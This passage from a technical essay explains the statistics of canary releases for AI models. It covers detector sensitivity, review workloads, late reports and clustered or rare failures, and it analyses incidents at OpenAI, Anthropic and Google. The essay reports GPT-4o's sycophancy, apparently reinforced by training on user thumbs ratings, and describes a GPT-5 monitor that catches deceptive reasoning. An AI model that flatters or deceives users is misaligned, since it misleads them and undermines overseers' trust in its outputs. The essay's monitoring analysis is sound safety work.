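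Large increases in errors are even easier to detect. If the new version failed 20% of requests, every canary minute would be worse than every baseline minute, and the exact p-value would be 0.8% with only five minutes of data per arm. The judge also avoids many false alarms. In one of Spinnaker's examples, the response time rises by 23%, more than the 20% the team allows, but the canary passes because the data are too noisy to show that the rise is real.

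This design is sensible for detecting broken builds, overloaded servers and slower code, as long as nobody reruns the test until they get the result they want. It is deliberately simple because the Spinnaker team prefers scoring methods that are easy to interpret, so that engineers can understand why a release failed.

### Google's Canary Analysis Service

Google's own service, as Davidovič and Beyer described it in 2018, fails the whole evaluation if any check fails. A significant rise in dangerous answers would therefore fail the evaluation even if 19 other metrics were healthy, whereas Kayenta could still pass the release.

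Each check applies a statistical function to the time series from the canary and the control. Engineers can choose the function, such as a Student's t-test, which compares averages, or a rule that imitates how a person would compare two graphs. If they don't, the service may run dozens of tests with different settings and use past releases to decide which results to take seriously. Davidovič and Beyer did not want to require product engineers to know statistics, and accepted a possible loss of accuracy so that more teams would use the service.

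All the automatic tests are relative comparisons, which work badly for metrics that are usually zero. In a t-test on 60 one-minute values per version, if the control is all zeros and one canary minute contains failures, the t-statistic is exactly 1, whether that minute contains one failure or a thousand. This is too low to raise an alarm, but if three canary minutes contain one failure each, the statistic is 1.76, which is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. If the versions are equally good and three bad minutes occur, all three will fall in the canary about one time in eight and cause a false alarm.

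According to Davidovič and Beyer, this limitation had little practical effect at Google, partly because it was easy to work around. That is plausible for a service that mostly monitored crashes, errors and response times.

The learning system stores how often each test passed in similar past releases, giving more weight to recent releases and those in the same location. If the share of passes falls below a minimum, the service treats a failure as expected and ignores it. This prevents a naturally erratic metric from blocking every release. However, if engineers keep retrying a release with a dangerous defect, the service eventually ignores the test failures caused by that defect.

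Suppose a test has passed 20 times, its minimum pass rate is 90% and all past results have equal weight. After two failed attempts, the pass rate is 20/22, or 91%, and the service still counts a failure. After a third, the rate is 20/23, or 87%, so the service ignores the failure on the fourth attempt, even though the defect hasn't changed. Davidovič and Beyer expected this risk to decline as the service became more reliable and engineers became more inclined to investigate failures than to retry.

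A rare failure can get through on a retry even without any learning. A five-minute canary, the shortest the service allows, has a 3.4% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses. If a check catches the failure and the engineer, suspecting a fluke, runs the canary again, the second run has a 96.6% chance of not containing the failure. Someone should therefore read the response that caused the alarm before anyone repeats the canary.

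The service also doesn't report how much evidence supports its result. By design, it returns no p-value or confidence score, because the release tool would need its own rules for interpreting them. This makes automation easier, but a pass after five minutes looks the same as a pass after a day, even though the longer canary would have contained almost 300 times as many responses.

Davidovič and Beyer report that the service probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and that teams that didn't use it had noticeably more incidents serious enough to require a written review. The difference is some evidence of a benefit, but teams chose whether to use the service, and careful teams may have adopted it more often. Google's reviews of major outages also showed which features the service lacked. If a missing feature would have prevented a $10 million outage, the developers took this as proof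 that it was worth that amount and typically built it. This method is good for finding gaps in a canary system, but it only finds failures that have already caused a major incident.

### Argo Rollouts and Flagger

Argo Rollouts and Flagger control releases on Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of servers. By default, they query the monitoring system at regular intervals and compare the result with a fixed threshold, rather than making a statistical comparison.

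In the main example in Argo Rollouts' *Analysis & Progressive Delivery*, the new version receives 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of traffic for ten minutes each, then all of it. Starting at the 40% stage, the tool checks every five minutes whether at least 95% of requests succeed. After three failed checks, it sends all traffic back to the old version. In the example service, the new version would give about 139,000 responses in those 40 minutes, more than the 1% canary gives in a day. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about 14 of those responses would be dangerous. Even if the system recorded each one as an error, the success rate would still be 99.99%.

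Flagger's *How it works* describes a stricter threshold but a faster schedule. The new version's share rises by five percentage points a minute, from 5% to 50%, while Flagger checks that at least 99% of requests succeed and that response times stay below 500 milliseconds. A release without problems is complete after about ten minutes and, in the example service, 19,000 responses. Finding no failures among those responses would put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 in 6,400, or roughly 1,600 failures a day after full release. The built-in check shows less than that, because it passes a version that fails 1% of requests, which would be 100,000 a day.

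These numbers come from sample configurations, which engineers should adapt to their own service. But engineers tend to copy samples, which can contain mistakes. One Argo Rollouts example accepts an error rate of up to 95%, presumably a mistake for 5%.

Argo Rollouts and Flagger are better suited than Kayenta's default judge to stopping a release after a single severe failure, because their fixed thresholds can be set to do so. In Argo Rollouts, engineers can define a measurement as failed if the count of dangerous answers is one or more. The tool allows no failed measurements by default, so the first one ends the rollout. Flagger's *Metrics Analysis* describes custom queries with a permitted range. Setting the maximum to zero has the same effect if the team also lowers the number of failed checks that triggers a rollback. The sample configuration sets that number at ten, so failures in a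 single minute would not trigger a rollback.

Argo Rollouts can also pause a rollout until someone decides whether to continue. It does this when a measurement is inconclusive, meaning that it meets neither the success condition nor the failure condition. For example, a team could define zero dangerous answers as a success and three or more as a failure. One or two would then pause the release at its current share of traffic while a reviewer reads them.

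A rule for catching rare failures has to count them over the whole period it checks. The Argo Rollouts examples instead use irate, a function in the common monitoring system Prometheus that calculates a rate from only the last two readings in the chosen period. If Prometheus takes a reading every 15 seconds, a check every five minutes covers only 15 of the 300 seconds. This is adequate for a constant stream of errors, but it would miss most single failures. The failure counter should also start at zero before the canary begins, because if it first appears with a value of 1, Prometheus normally does not register an increase.

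Empty results are also a problem in Argo Rollouts, where engineers decide whether a query that returns nothing counts as a success or a failure. An empty result should pass for a count of dangerous answers, where it usually means zero, but not for the overall success rate, where it may mean that the canary received no traffic. A background analysis without a fixed number of measurements succeeds when the rollout ends unless too many measurements have failed, so the release passes once the scheduled time is over. Engineers who want passing to depend on the amount of evidence have to add a condition that the canary has handled a minimum number of responses.

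## Whether a harmful response is recorded as a failure

The formulas so far count only recorded failures. A server crash is easy to record, but a model usually returns dangerous advice promptly and without an error code, so the metrics that tools like Kayenta typically compare don't change. When an agent deletes a database, the cloud provider's system may log the command as a success.

Canary operators therefore need a detector. The detector can be a classifier that scores each response, a rule such as a keyword search, a user who complains, or a reviewer who reads responses. All of them miss some failures and flag some harmless responses.

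### Failures that the detector misses

The sensitivity of a detector, s, is the probability that it flags a response that really contains a failure. Each response then produces a recorded failure with probability s × p instead of p, and a 95% chance of recording at least one takes about

n ≈ 3 / (s × p)

responses. For a failure rate of one in a million, the example canary needs 30 days with a perfect detector, 33 days with a sensitivity of 90% and 60 days with 50%. Complaints may be much less sensitive. If only one in a hundred people who receive a dangerous answer reports it, the canary would have to run for more than eight years.

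The upper limit after a clean canary grows in the same way, from 3/n to 3/(s × n). For one clean day in the example service, a detector that catches half of the failures raises the limit on failures after full release from 300 to 600 a day.

Some detectors are fairly sensitive. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that checks the model's written reasoning for signs that the model is deceiving the user. The monitor caught 84% of the deceptive conversations in an internal labelled set. At that sensitivity, the 30 days would lengthen to 36. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, warns that such detection often relies on reasoning that reveals the model's intent, and that future models' reasoning may be harder to read.

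Other detectors miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined the automated quality check of an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model judged each test conversation, and people then read the same conversations in full. In one batch, the readers found nine recurring problems, and the check had caught two of them. In another batch, of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, and the check had caught none.

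The judge had flagged many of the problems, writing notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form only had categories for the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under brand voice. The pass or fail decision depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed conditions, not on these scores.

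Zhang and colleagues studied one product with deliberately difficult conversations, so their percentages may not apply elsewhere. The disconnected check is a more general danger because it looks the same as a check that has found nothing wrong. A team can test for a disconnected check by running a known dangerous response through the whole system and seeing whether the release stops.

People miss failures too. Two annotators in the same study independently read 80 conversations and found 15 genuine defects between them, but one annotator caught only eight or nine of these.

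Measuring a detector's sensitivity is difficult when failures are rare. Even when it is tested on 100 real failures, the 95% margin of error for a sensitivity of 90% is about six percentage points. If one response in a million is a failure, finding 100 failures would require reading about 100 million random responses. Teams usually have to write examples themselves or collect them from adversarial tests, and a detector may do better on those than on live traffic.

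Low sensitivity doesn't bias the comparison between canary and baseline if it is the same in both. It only reduces the counts, so detecting a doubling with a sensitivity of 50% takes 36 days instead of 18. But an update can change the sensitivity. If a new version gives dangerous advice twice as often, but its warmer tone halves the share of recipients who complain, both versions will receive the same number of complaints.

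### Real failures among false flags

The false positive rate, v, is the probability that the detector flags a harmless response. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the failure occurs once in a million responses. In a million responses, the detector flags an average of 0.9 real failures and about 1,000 harmless responses, so about one flag in 1,100 is a real failure.

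Stopping a release at the first flag is impractical under these conditions because the example canary would produce about 100 flags a day. Comparing the number of flags in the canary and the baseline is also impractical, because the flag rate rises by less than 1% if dangerous advice doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000 responses. With arms of equal size, detecting this rise takes about 155 million responses per arm, or more than four years, instead of 18 days.

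The false positive rate would also have to be the same for both versions. If the new version writes more about medication and this raises the rate from 0.1% to 0.11%, the canary gets ten more false positives a day, while the doubling of dangerous advice adds only 0.9 flags a day.

When a detector's error rates are known, a simple formula can correct for them. The overall flag rate F is

F = s × p + v × (1 − p)

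and solving for p gives

p = (F − v) / (s − v)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to language models that judge other models' answers. It works well for common failures. OpenAI's deception monitor flagged about 2.1% of the responses of one GPT-5 model in conversations representative of live use. On the labelled test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and its sensitivity was 84%. If both figures also held in live use, the true rate would be 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84, or about 2.0%, which is close to the flagged rate because the false flags and the missed cases nearly cancel.

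When failures are rare, correcting the measured failure rate for the monitor's errors requires unrealistic precision. On the same assumption, the monitor would wrongly flag about 0.4% of all responses. If the failure occurred once in a million responses, the monitor would produce an average of about 4,000 false flags and 0.84 correct ones per million responses. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the estimated false-flag rate would change the corrected failure rate by about 120 in a million, which is about 120 times the true rate.

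*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to convert a limit on the failure rate, a, into a limit on the flag rate:

v + (s − v) × a

With the 90% classifier, a limit of one failure in a million becomes 1,000.9 flags in a million. The example canary would have to run for more than 90 years to show that a version with no failures is below this limit, even if the team knew the false positive rate exactly.

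The correction is also useless if the detector never flags anything. Zhang and colleagues point out that adjusting a flag rate of zero could not have recovered the 23 defects their readers found. The rule of three also gives no upper limit when the sensitivity might be zero.

### Reviewing the flagged responses

The practical solution is to check the flags before counting them. A fast classifier screens every response, and a slower, more accurate reviewer reads only the flagged ones. At about 100 flags a day and three minutes each, reviewing the example canary takes about five hours a day.

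Reviewers also make mistakes. In the following table, each reviewer recognises 90% of the real failures but wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless responses as failures, and their mistakes are independent. The figures are for a million responses, or ten days of the example canary.

| Stage | Responses examined | Real failures kept | Harmless responses kept | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
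| First reviewer | 1,001 | 0.81 | 10 | 7.5% |
| Second reviewer | 11 | 0.73 | 0.1 | 88% |

After one review, more than nine in ten "confirmed" failures would still be mistakes. A second reviewer fixes this with little extra work, since only 11 responses are left to read. But overall sensitivity falls to 73%, which lengthens the canary from 30 days to 41. The review takes about 210 hours over that time. Reviewers will often misjudge the same responses, so the second review probably removes fewer mistakes than the table shows.

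Teams can reduce the review work by raising the score at which the classifier flags a response, but the classifier then misses more failures. A common summary of a classifier's quality, the AUROC, does not show this trade-off. It is the probability that a random failure gets a higher score than a random harmless response. The following figures show the trade-off for a classifier with a high AUROC of 99%. They assume that the scores of failures and harmless responses follow normal distributions with the same spread, the failure rate is one in a million, reviewers make no mistakes, and the canary runs until it has a 95% chance of a confirmed failure.

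| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Length of the canary | Total review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 36 days | 1,800 hours |
| 0.1% | 58% | 52 days | 260 hours |
| 0.01% | 33% | 90 days | 45 hours |
| 1 in a million | 7% | 418 days | 2 hours |

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) makes a similar criticism of detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It recommends setting a strict limit on false positives, measuring sensitivity separately for each kind of attack, and checking the false positive rate on harmless traffic that resembles live use, since a threshold chosen on other data may flag far more than intended.

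*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports such a measurement from a month of live traffic through Anthropic's two-stage system for guarding against requests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The first stage, a probe of the model's internal activity that uses little compute, passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more. The whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first stage can have more false positives because its flags only trigger a check by the second stage, while a flag from the old system meant a refusal.

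In the example canary, a system like this would examine 5,500 responses a day more closely and leave about 50 for people to read, half as many as with the 0.1% classifier. The live trial could not measure sensitivity because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the system missed, so Cunningham and colleagues relied on hired attackers for that part of the evaluation.

Changes in a user's mood can also help narrow the search. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsens and then determine whether the model caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. For a one-in-a-million failure, reviewers would still have to check hundreds of thousands of conversations to find each case, so this method can't replace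 a specific detector. It is more useful for discovering kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for. Sheahan also found that stronger models were better judges and identified some problems that users seemed not to notice.

OpenAI has since described another method, LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose which data to examine. A strong model could replace the first human reviewer and remove most of the labour in the example, but it may make mistakes similar to those of the classifier and the model under test.

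A larger baseline also takes longer to review. Using the whole service as the baseline roughly halves the time needed to detect a doubling, but the service produces 10,000 flags a day, which would take 500 hours to read. A baseline the same size as the canary raises the review time from five hours to ten. A team can instead review a random sample of the service's flags. Reviewers should not know which version wrote a response, because they may judge the new one more strictly.

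### Reports that arrive after the canary

Some failures become visible only later. Sheahan describes a user who made an ambiguous request for a small program to delete selected data in a spreadsheet. ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows, and the error was hard to spot until the user ran the program and complained about losing all the data.

Suppose reports of a certain failure take two weeks on average to arrive, with delays that follow an exponential distribution. If the average delay is d days and the canary lasts T days, the share of reports that have arrived when it ends is

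1 − (d / T) × (1 − e^(−T/d))

This share is 3.5% for a one-day canary and 59% for a 30-day canary. Reports that arrive after the decision can't influence it, so sensitivity falls further.

A new version that gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 responses produces about ten harmful answers in a one-day canary. If half of the people affected eventually report it, the team can expect five reports, but only 0.17 by the end of the day. The team has a 16% chance of receiving at least one report by then.

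Sending all traffic back to the old version and waiting two more weeks raises that chance to 96% without exposing anyone else. Continuing the canary for those two weeks would bring in more reports, but would also produce about 140 more dangerous answers. A pause between stages can therefore be safer than a longer canary when people report harm late. To attribute the late reports, the operator has to record which version produced each response. If the new version changes how quickly people complain, comparing the versions requires a method that accounts for reporting delay, such as Lindon and Kallus's.

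Some harm builds up over many conversations and never leads to a complaint about a particular answer. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that one of the first signs that ChatGPT was affecting some users' sense of reality came in March 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. No release metric included these emails. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on 3 October, about seven months later, the company deployed an update for users in distress after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The update reduced inadequate responses by 65–80%.

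### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users passed every quantitative check OpenAI used to decide on the launch. Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions down to the few with the best scores on intelligence and safety tests. Four employees say in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated New York Times story, that users in the A/B tests preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

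OpenAI judged these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which can improve when a model flatters people. It had also added the thumbs ratings as a reward signal when training the update, so it had trained the model to do well on one of the measures it then used in the tests. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident that users liked the update.

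Before the launch, experts also tried the model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Accounts of the result differ. OpenAI writes that some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off but were more concerned with tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the New York Times' reporting, says that the team responsible for the behaviour of the model, HH, found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In both accounts, people noticed a problem that the metrics missed, and OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics.

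The update reached everyone on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery and started the rollback on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission in that statement that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

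This failure was not extremely rare. If a detector had marked 5% of the old model's answers and 10% of the new model's as sycophantic, about 340 answers from each would have been enough to show the difference with 80% power. These percentages are illustrative, but even a small A/B test at OpenAI collects far more than 340 answers per model. The test did not measure sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but their methods were not yet part of the release process.

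OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to the release process and introduce an optional early test phase for some releases. By August 2025, it was measuring sycophancy in live A/B tests of GPT-5. In a random sample of responses, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o model.

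Reviewing a random sample of responses doesn't depend on users complaining, but it works only for fairly common behaviour, not for failures that occur once in a million responses.

### Anthropic's three bugs of August and September 2025

Anthropic's case involved faults in the software that runs its models. A routing error that began on 5 August 2025 sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

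Two more bugs arrived in late August. One occasionally made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code. The other came from a fault in a compiler, the software that prepares programs for a particular chip, and could exclude the most probable next word from the model's choices. The three bugs affected different models and platforms at different rates, so users' reports seemed inconsistent.

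The routing was also "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to answer that user's follow-up requests too. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of users of its coding tool, Claude Code, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some users had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. A per-user measure might have shown the problem more clearly than an average over all requests.

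Besides its canary groups, Anthropic normally uses benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks. It says its tests didn't show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the bugs harder to find. A company with such rules can't assume that reviewers will be able to read every response its classifier flags.

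Users began complaining in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, and it did not immediately connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with the load change. It fixed the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix to its own platforms and Google Cloud's on 16 September.

If a routing error affects 0.8% of requests, a sample of 375 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. The example canary handles that many in about five minutes. But the affected requests still received answers, and nothing marked them as failures.

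Sample size matters more if a team has only a general measure of quality. Suppose 5% of answers are normally poor, and the wrong servers raise this to 20% for the requests they handle. The overall share of poor answers rises only from 5% to 5.12%, and detecting this takes about 410,000 answers per arm, or four days in the example canary. If the team separates results by server type, it needs only about 57 answers from each type. The canary would send that many requests to the wrong servers in less than two hours.

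Anthropic responded by developing tests that better distinguish working from broken versions, and by building tools to investigate user feedback while preserving privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. Such a check takes little compute and is probably very accurate, but someone has to know about the failure before they can write the check.

The company also decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. A canary for the 5 August change could not have shown the jump on 29 August unless it ran for more than three weeks. Continuous tests can detect such a jump whenever it occurs, if they are sensitive to the kind of damage it causes.

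## Failures that the canary's traffic does not contain

Even a perfect detector can only mark failures that happen during the canary. The formula for the chance of seeing at least one failure assumes that canary responses are independent random draws from the traffic the new version will handle after full release. Real traffic often violates this assumption, usually in ways that make a clean canary less informative than the formula implies.

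### Failures that only a few users can trigger

Many services assign whole users to the canary, so that each person keeps the same version. Suppose only 200 users of the example service can trigger a failure, perhaps because they combine an uncommon language with an uncommon tool. A canary with 1% of users has a 13% chance (0.99^200) of including none of them. If only 50 users can trigger the failure, the chance is 61%. Running the canary for longer doesn't change these odds, because its users stay the same.

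Suppose each of the 50 users would receive a dangerous answer once every five days. After full release, the service would give ten dangerous answers a day, or one in a million responses. The earlier formula gives a 30-day canary a 95% chance of including at least one of these answers. If the canary keeps the same users throughout, the chance is only 39%.

A version of the rule of three applies to users. If a canary that serves a fraction f of users runs indefinitely without a particular failure, the 95% upper limit on the number of users who can trigger that failure is about 3/f, or 300 users for a 1% canary and 30 for a 10% canary.

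Sensitive conversations are concentrated in this way. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the example service had the same mix and 2.5 million weekly users, about 1,750 users would show such signs each week, and a week's canary would contain about 70 such messages from about 18 of them. If one in a hundred of the 1,750 could trigger a failure, the whole service would have about 18 such users, and the canary would have an 84% chance of including none of them.

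A bug in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows how long a failure concentrated among a few users can last. Fitch reports in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that a security routine removed settings that tell programs where to find their libraries. This made no difference to most users, but it affected some who ran numerical software or used graphics processors. One benchmark slowed from 0.24 to 2.7 seconds with no error message. The first affected version appeared on 1 October 2025, and OpenAI merged Fitch's fix 100 days later. In the meantime, a team at OpenAI spent a week investigating complaints about Codex full-time and found no single large cause, according to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). The harm was mild, but a dangerous failure could also be concentrated among a few users.

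The operator can draw a new 1% of users every day. In the example with 50 users, this raises the chance of seeing a failure within 30 days from 39% to 93%. However, 26% of all users would try the new version at some point during the month, and nobody would use it long enough to reveal a failure that develops over several days.

### Failures that come in clusters

Responses in the same session (one conversation or one continuous agent run) also tend to resemble each other. If a model misinterprets someone's situation, it may give dangerous advice in several answers in a row.

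Suppose each session has m responses, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. If one response has variance σ², the variance of the session's total is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If a session has m responses, each with variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. If the responses were independent, it would be mσ². Survey statisticians call the extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the design effect. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size. For 20 responses per session and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so a one-day canary of 100,000 responses provides about as much information as 9,500 independent ones.

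For a rare failure, a correlation of 0.5 means that if one answer in a session is dangerous, each of the other 19 has about a 50% chance of being dangerous. If every affected session contains about ten dangerous answers, a failure rate of one in a million corresponds to about one affected session a day across the whole service. The canary must then run for 315 days instead of 30 to have a 95% chance of including one of these sessions. The wait is shorter if the number of dangerous answers varies a lot between sessions, because more sessions then contain at least one.

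When a comparison with the baseline treats responses as independent, a design effect of 10.5 raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 31% if there are many failures. Counting affected sessions avoids this error but can't recover the lost information.

### Assigning requests, sessions or users

Assigning each request separately almost eliminates the clustering. On average, a canary response then shares its session with only 0.19 other canary responses, and the design effect falls to about 1.1. Every user also has some chance of reaching the new version. But the canary contains almost no sessions in which the new version wrote several answers in a row, and some failures occur only in such sessions.

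OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline when someone first expresses intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. Codex has a similar weakness. When a session becomes too long for the model to process, Codex replaces it with a summary, and Tibo reports that performance falls with each summary in the same session.

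The table below compares the three ways of assigning traffic for a canary share of 1%. The middle columns give the share of potential failures that the canary would contain. The last column uses the earlier example of 50 users who each receive a dangerous answer every five days, assuming each answer occurs in a separate session.

| Assignment | Failure needs one answer from the new version | Failure needs ten such answers in one session | Failure needs three sessions with the new version | Chance of missing the 50 users' failures for 30 days |
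|---|---|---|---|---|
| By request | 1% | practically none | practically none | 5% |
| By session | 1% | 1% | 1 in a million | 5% |
| By user | 1% | 1% | 1% | 61% |

Assigning each request to a version separately can also cause the new version's failures to be counted as the old version's. Google gives the example of a canary response that changes what the user asks next. If the old version handles that next request, its behaviour may change too. With a canary share of 1%, the old version would handle 99% of these follow-up requests, so nearly all the resulting failures would count against it.

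Assigning whole sessions is a reasonable default for failures within a conversation. For harm that builds up across conversations, the operator has to assign users and accept the risk of missing small groups. The operator can also run both kinds of canary one after the other.

### Failures that take time to develop

A canary can include the right users and still end too early. Google advises that canaries for systems with long jobs, such as video encoding, last at least as long as one job. A one-day canary contains only the first half of a two-day agent task.

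Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 to three separate changes. The problems involved both timing and unusual usage. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, because long thinking could make the interface appear frozen. In internal tests, the lower setting had slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened delays for most tasks. Users reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

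On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. The company later ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction on 20 April.

The change of 26 March is the most relevant to canaries. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the session so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. It also uses a cache, which makes follow-up requests faster and cheaper but expires after a period of inactivity. To make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour, Anthropic intended to delete old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block.

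The model kept working but gradually lost the reasons for what it was doing. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the software deleted even the reasoning from the current step. Users saw the model forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated deletions also prevented the cache from working, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

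The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and internal use. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after the release.

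These idle sessions are routine for some users, although Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison had 11 open in April, after recently closing dozens more, and estimated spending more time in them than in recently started sessions. If a release applies only to sessions started on the new version, this bug cannot occur in a canary shorter than an hour. It would probably have occurred many times in a one-day canary, but someone would still have had to recognise the forgetfulness as a defect.

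Records of whole sessions can help with that. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's outside audit of 6,852 session files with about 235,000 tool calls. The audit found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first towards editing it straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the reported symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found.

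Releasing to employees first helps find obvious defects, but their settings may differ from everyone else's in ways that hide a bug. The company has promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version. OpenAI had all its employees do so during the Codex investigation. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off, and planned to remove another 80. If all 140 could be set independently, they would allow more than 10^42 combinations.

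Attackers also need time to find a method that defeats a model's safeguards. Suppose they spend 100 hours a day on the example service and need 1,000 hours to find a method that works on the new version. After full release, they would find it in ten days. During a 1% canary, if only 1% of their hours went to the new version, they would need 1,000 days. Once they publish the method, the failure rate may jump from almost zero to a high level. A canary without failures is therefore weak evidence about this risk, because p is not constant.

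Other failures occur only at peak load. Google warns that an off-peak canary would probably miss performance defects, and some peaks are rare. ACM Queue cites the record activity on Barack Obama's Facebook page when he won the 2008 US presidential election, and the surges in posts at the climax of major sporting events. Traffic also changes over time, so even a perfect sample of this week's traffic may not represent next month's. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* adds that a model retrained in response to changing data may be corrupted by that change, which is another reason not to treat a short comparison as representative.

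### Failures that wait for a later change

In June 2025, a fault that had passed a staged rollout two weeks earlier caused a worldwide Google Cloud outage. On 29 May, Google had added a new quota check to Service Control, which checks whether each request to a Google service is authorised and within its quota, and released it region by region. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the faulty code path "was never exercised during this rollout" because only a certain policy change could trigger it. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes the same passage.

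On 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region when it read the blank fields. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished disabling the new check within 40 minutes. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one large region, where restarting programs overloaded a database.

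The new version handled millions of requests during the rollout, but none met the condition that triggers this failure. The n in the rule of three has to be the number of responses that met that condition, and the rule gives no limit when n is zero. If one response in 10,000 meets the condition, the example canary tests for the failure only ten times a day. After a day without failures, the model could still fail in up to 26% of such cases. That would be much more serious if a later change made the condition common.

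Some canary tools do not check whether the canary received any traffic. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) describes a tool for robots and other physical agents. One of the tool's automated tests requires that a canary with no traffic pass and go on to full release. This keeps a quiet period from blocking an update, but it gives a version with no canary evidence the same result as one with a long clean record.

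Sometimes the canary triggers the fault, but the failure comes after the health checks. In *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) describe such a case at Microsoft's service for directing internet traffic to customers' applications. On 29 October 2025, incompatible configuration data passed the health checks at every stage, and the crash came later, when a separate process cleaned up the old configuration. By then, the release system had stored the bad data as the "last known good" version, which it uses for automatic rollbacks.

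Microsoft addressed this by finishing all processing before each health check, so that this kind of fault appears within ten seconds. It also added stages and lengthened the rollout of customer configurations from 5–10 minutes to about 45. Doing the delayed work earlier seems the more important improvement. Tiwari and colleagues note that the service rolls out new software over two to three weeks, but a bug can still stay hidden until a particular combination of traffic and configuration triggers it.

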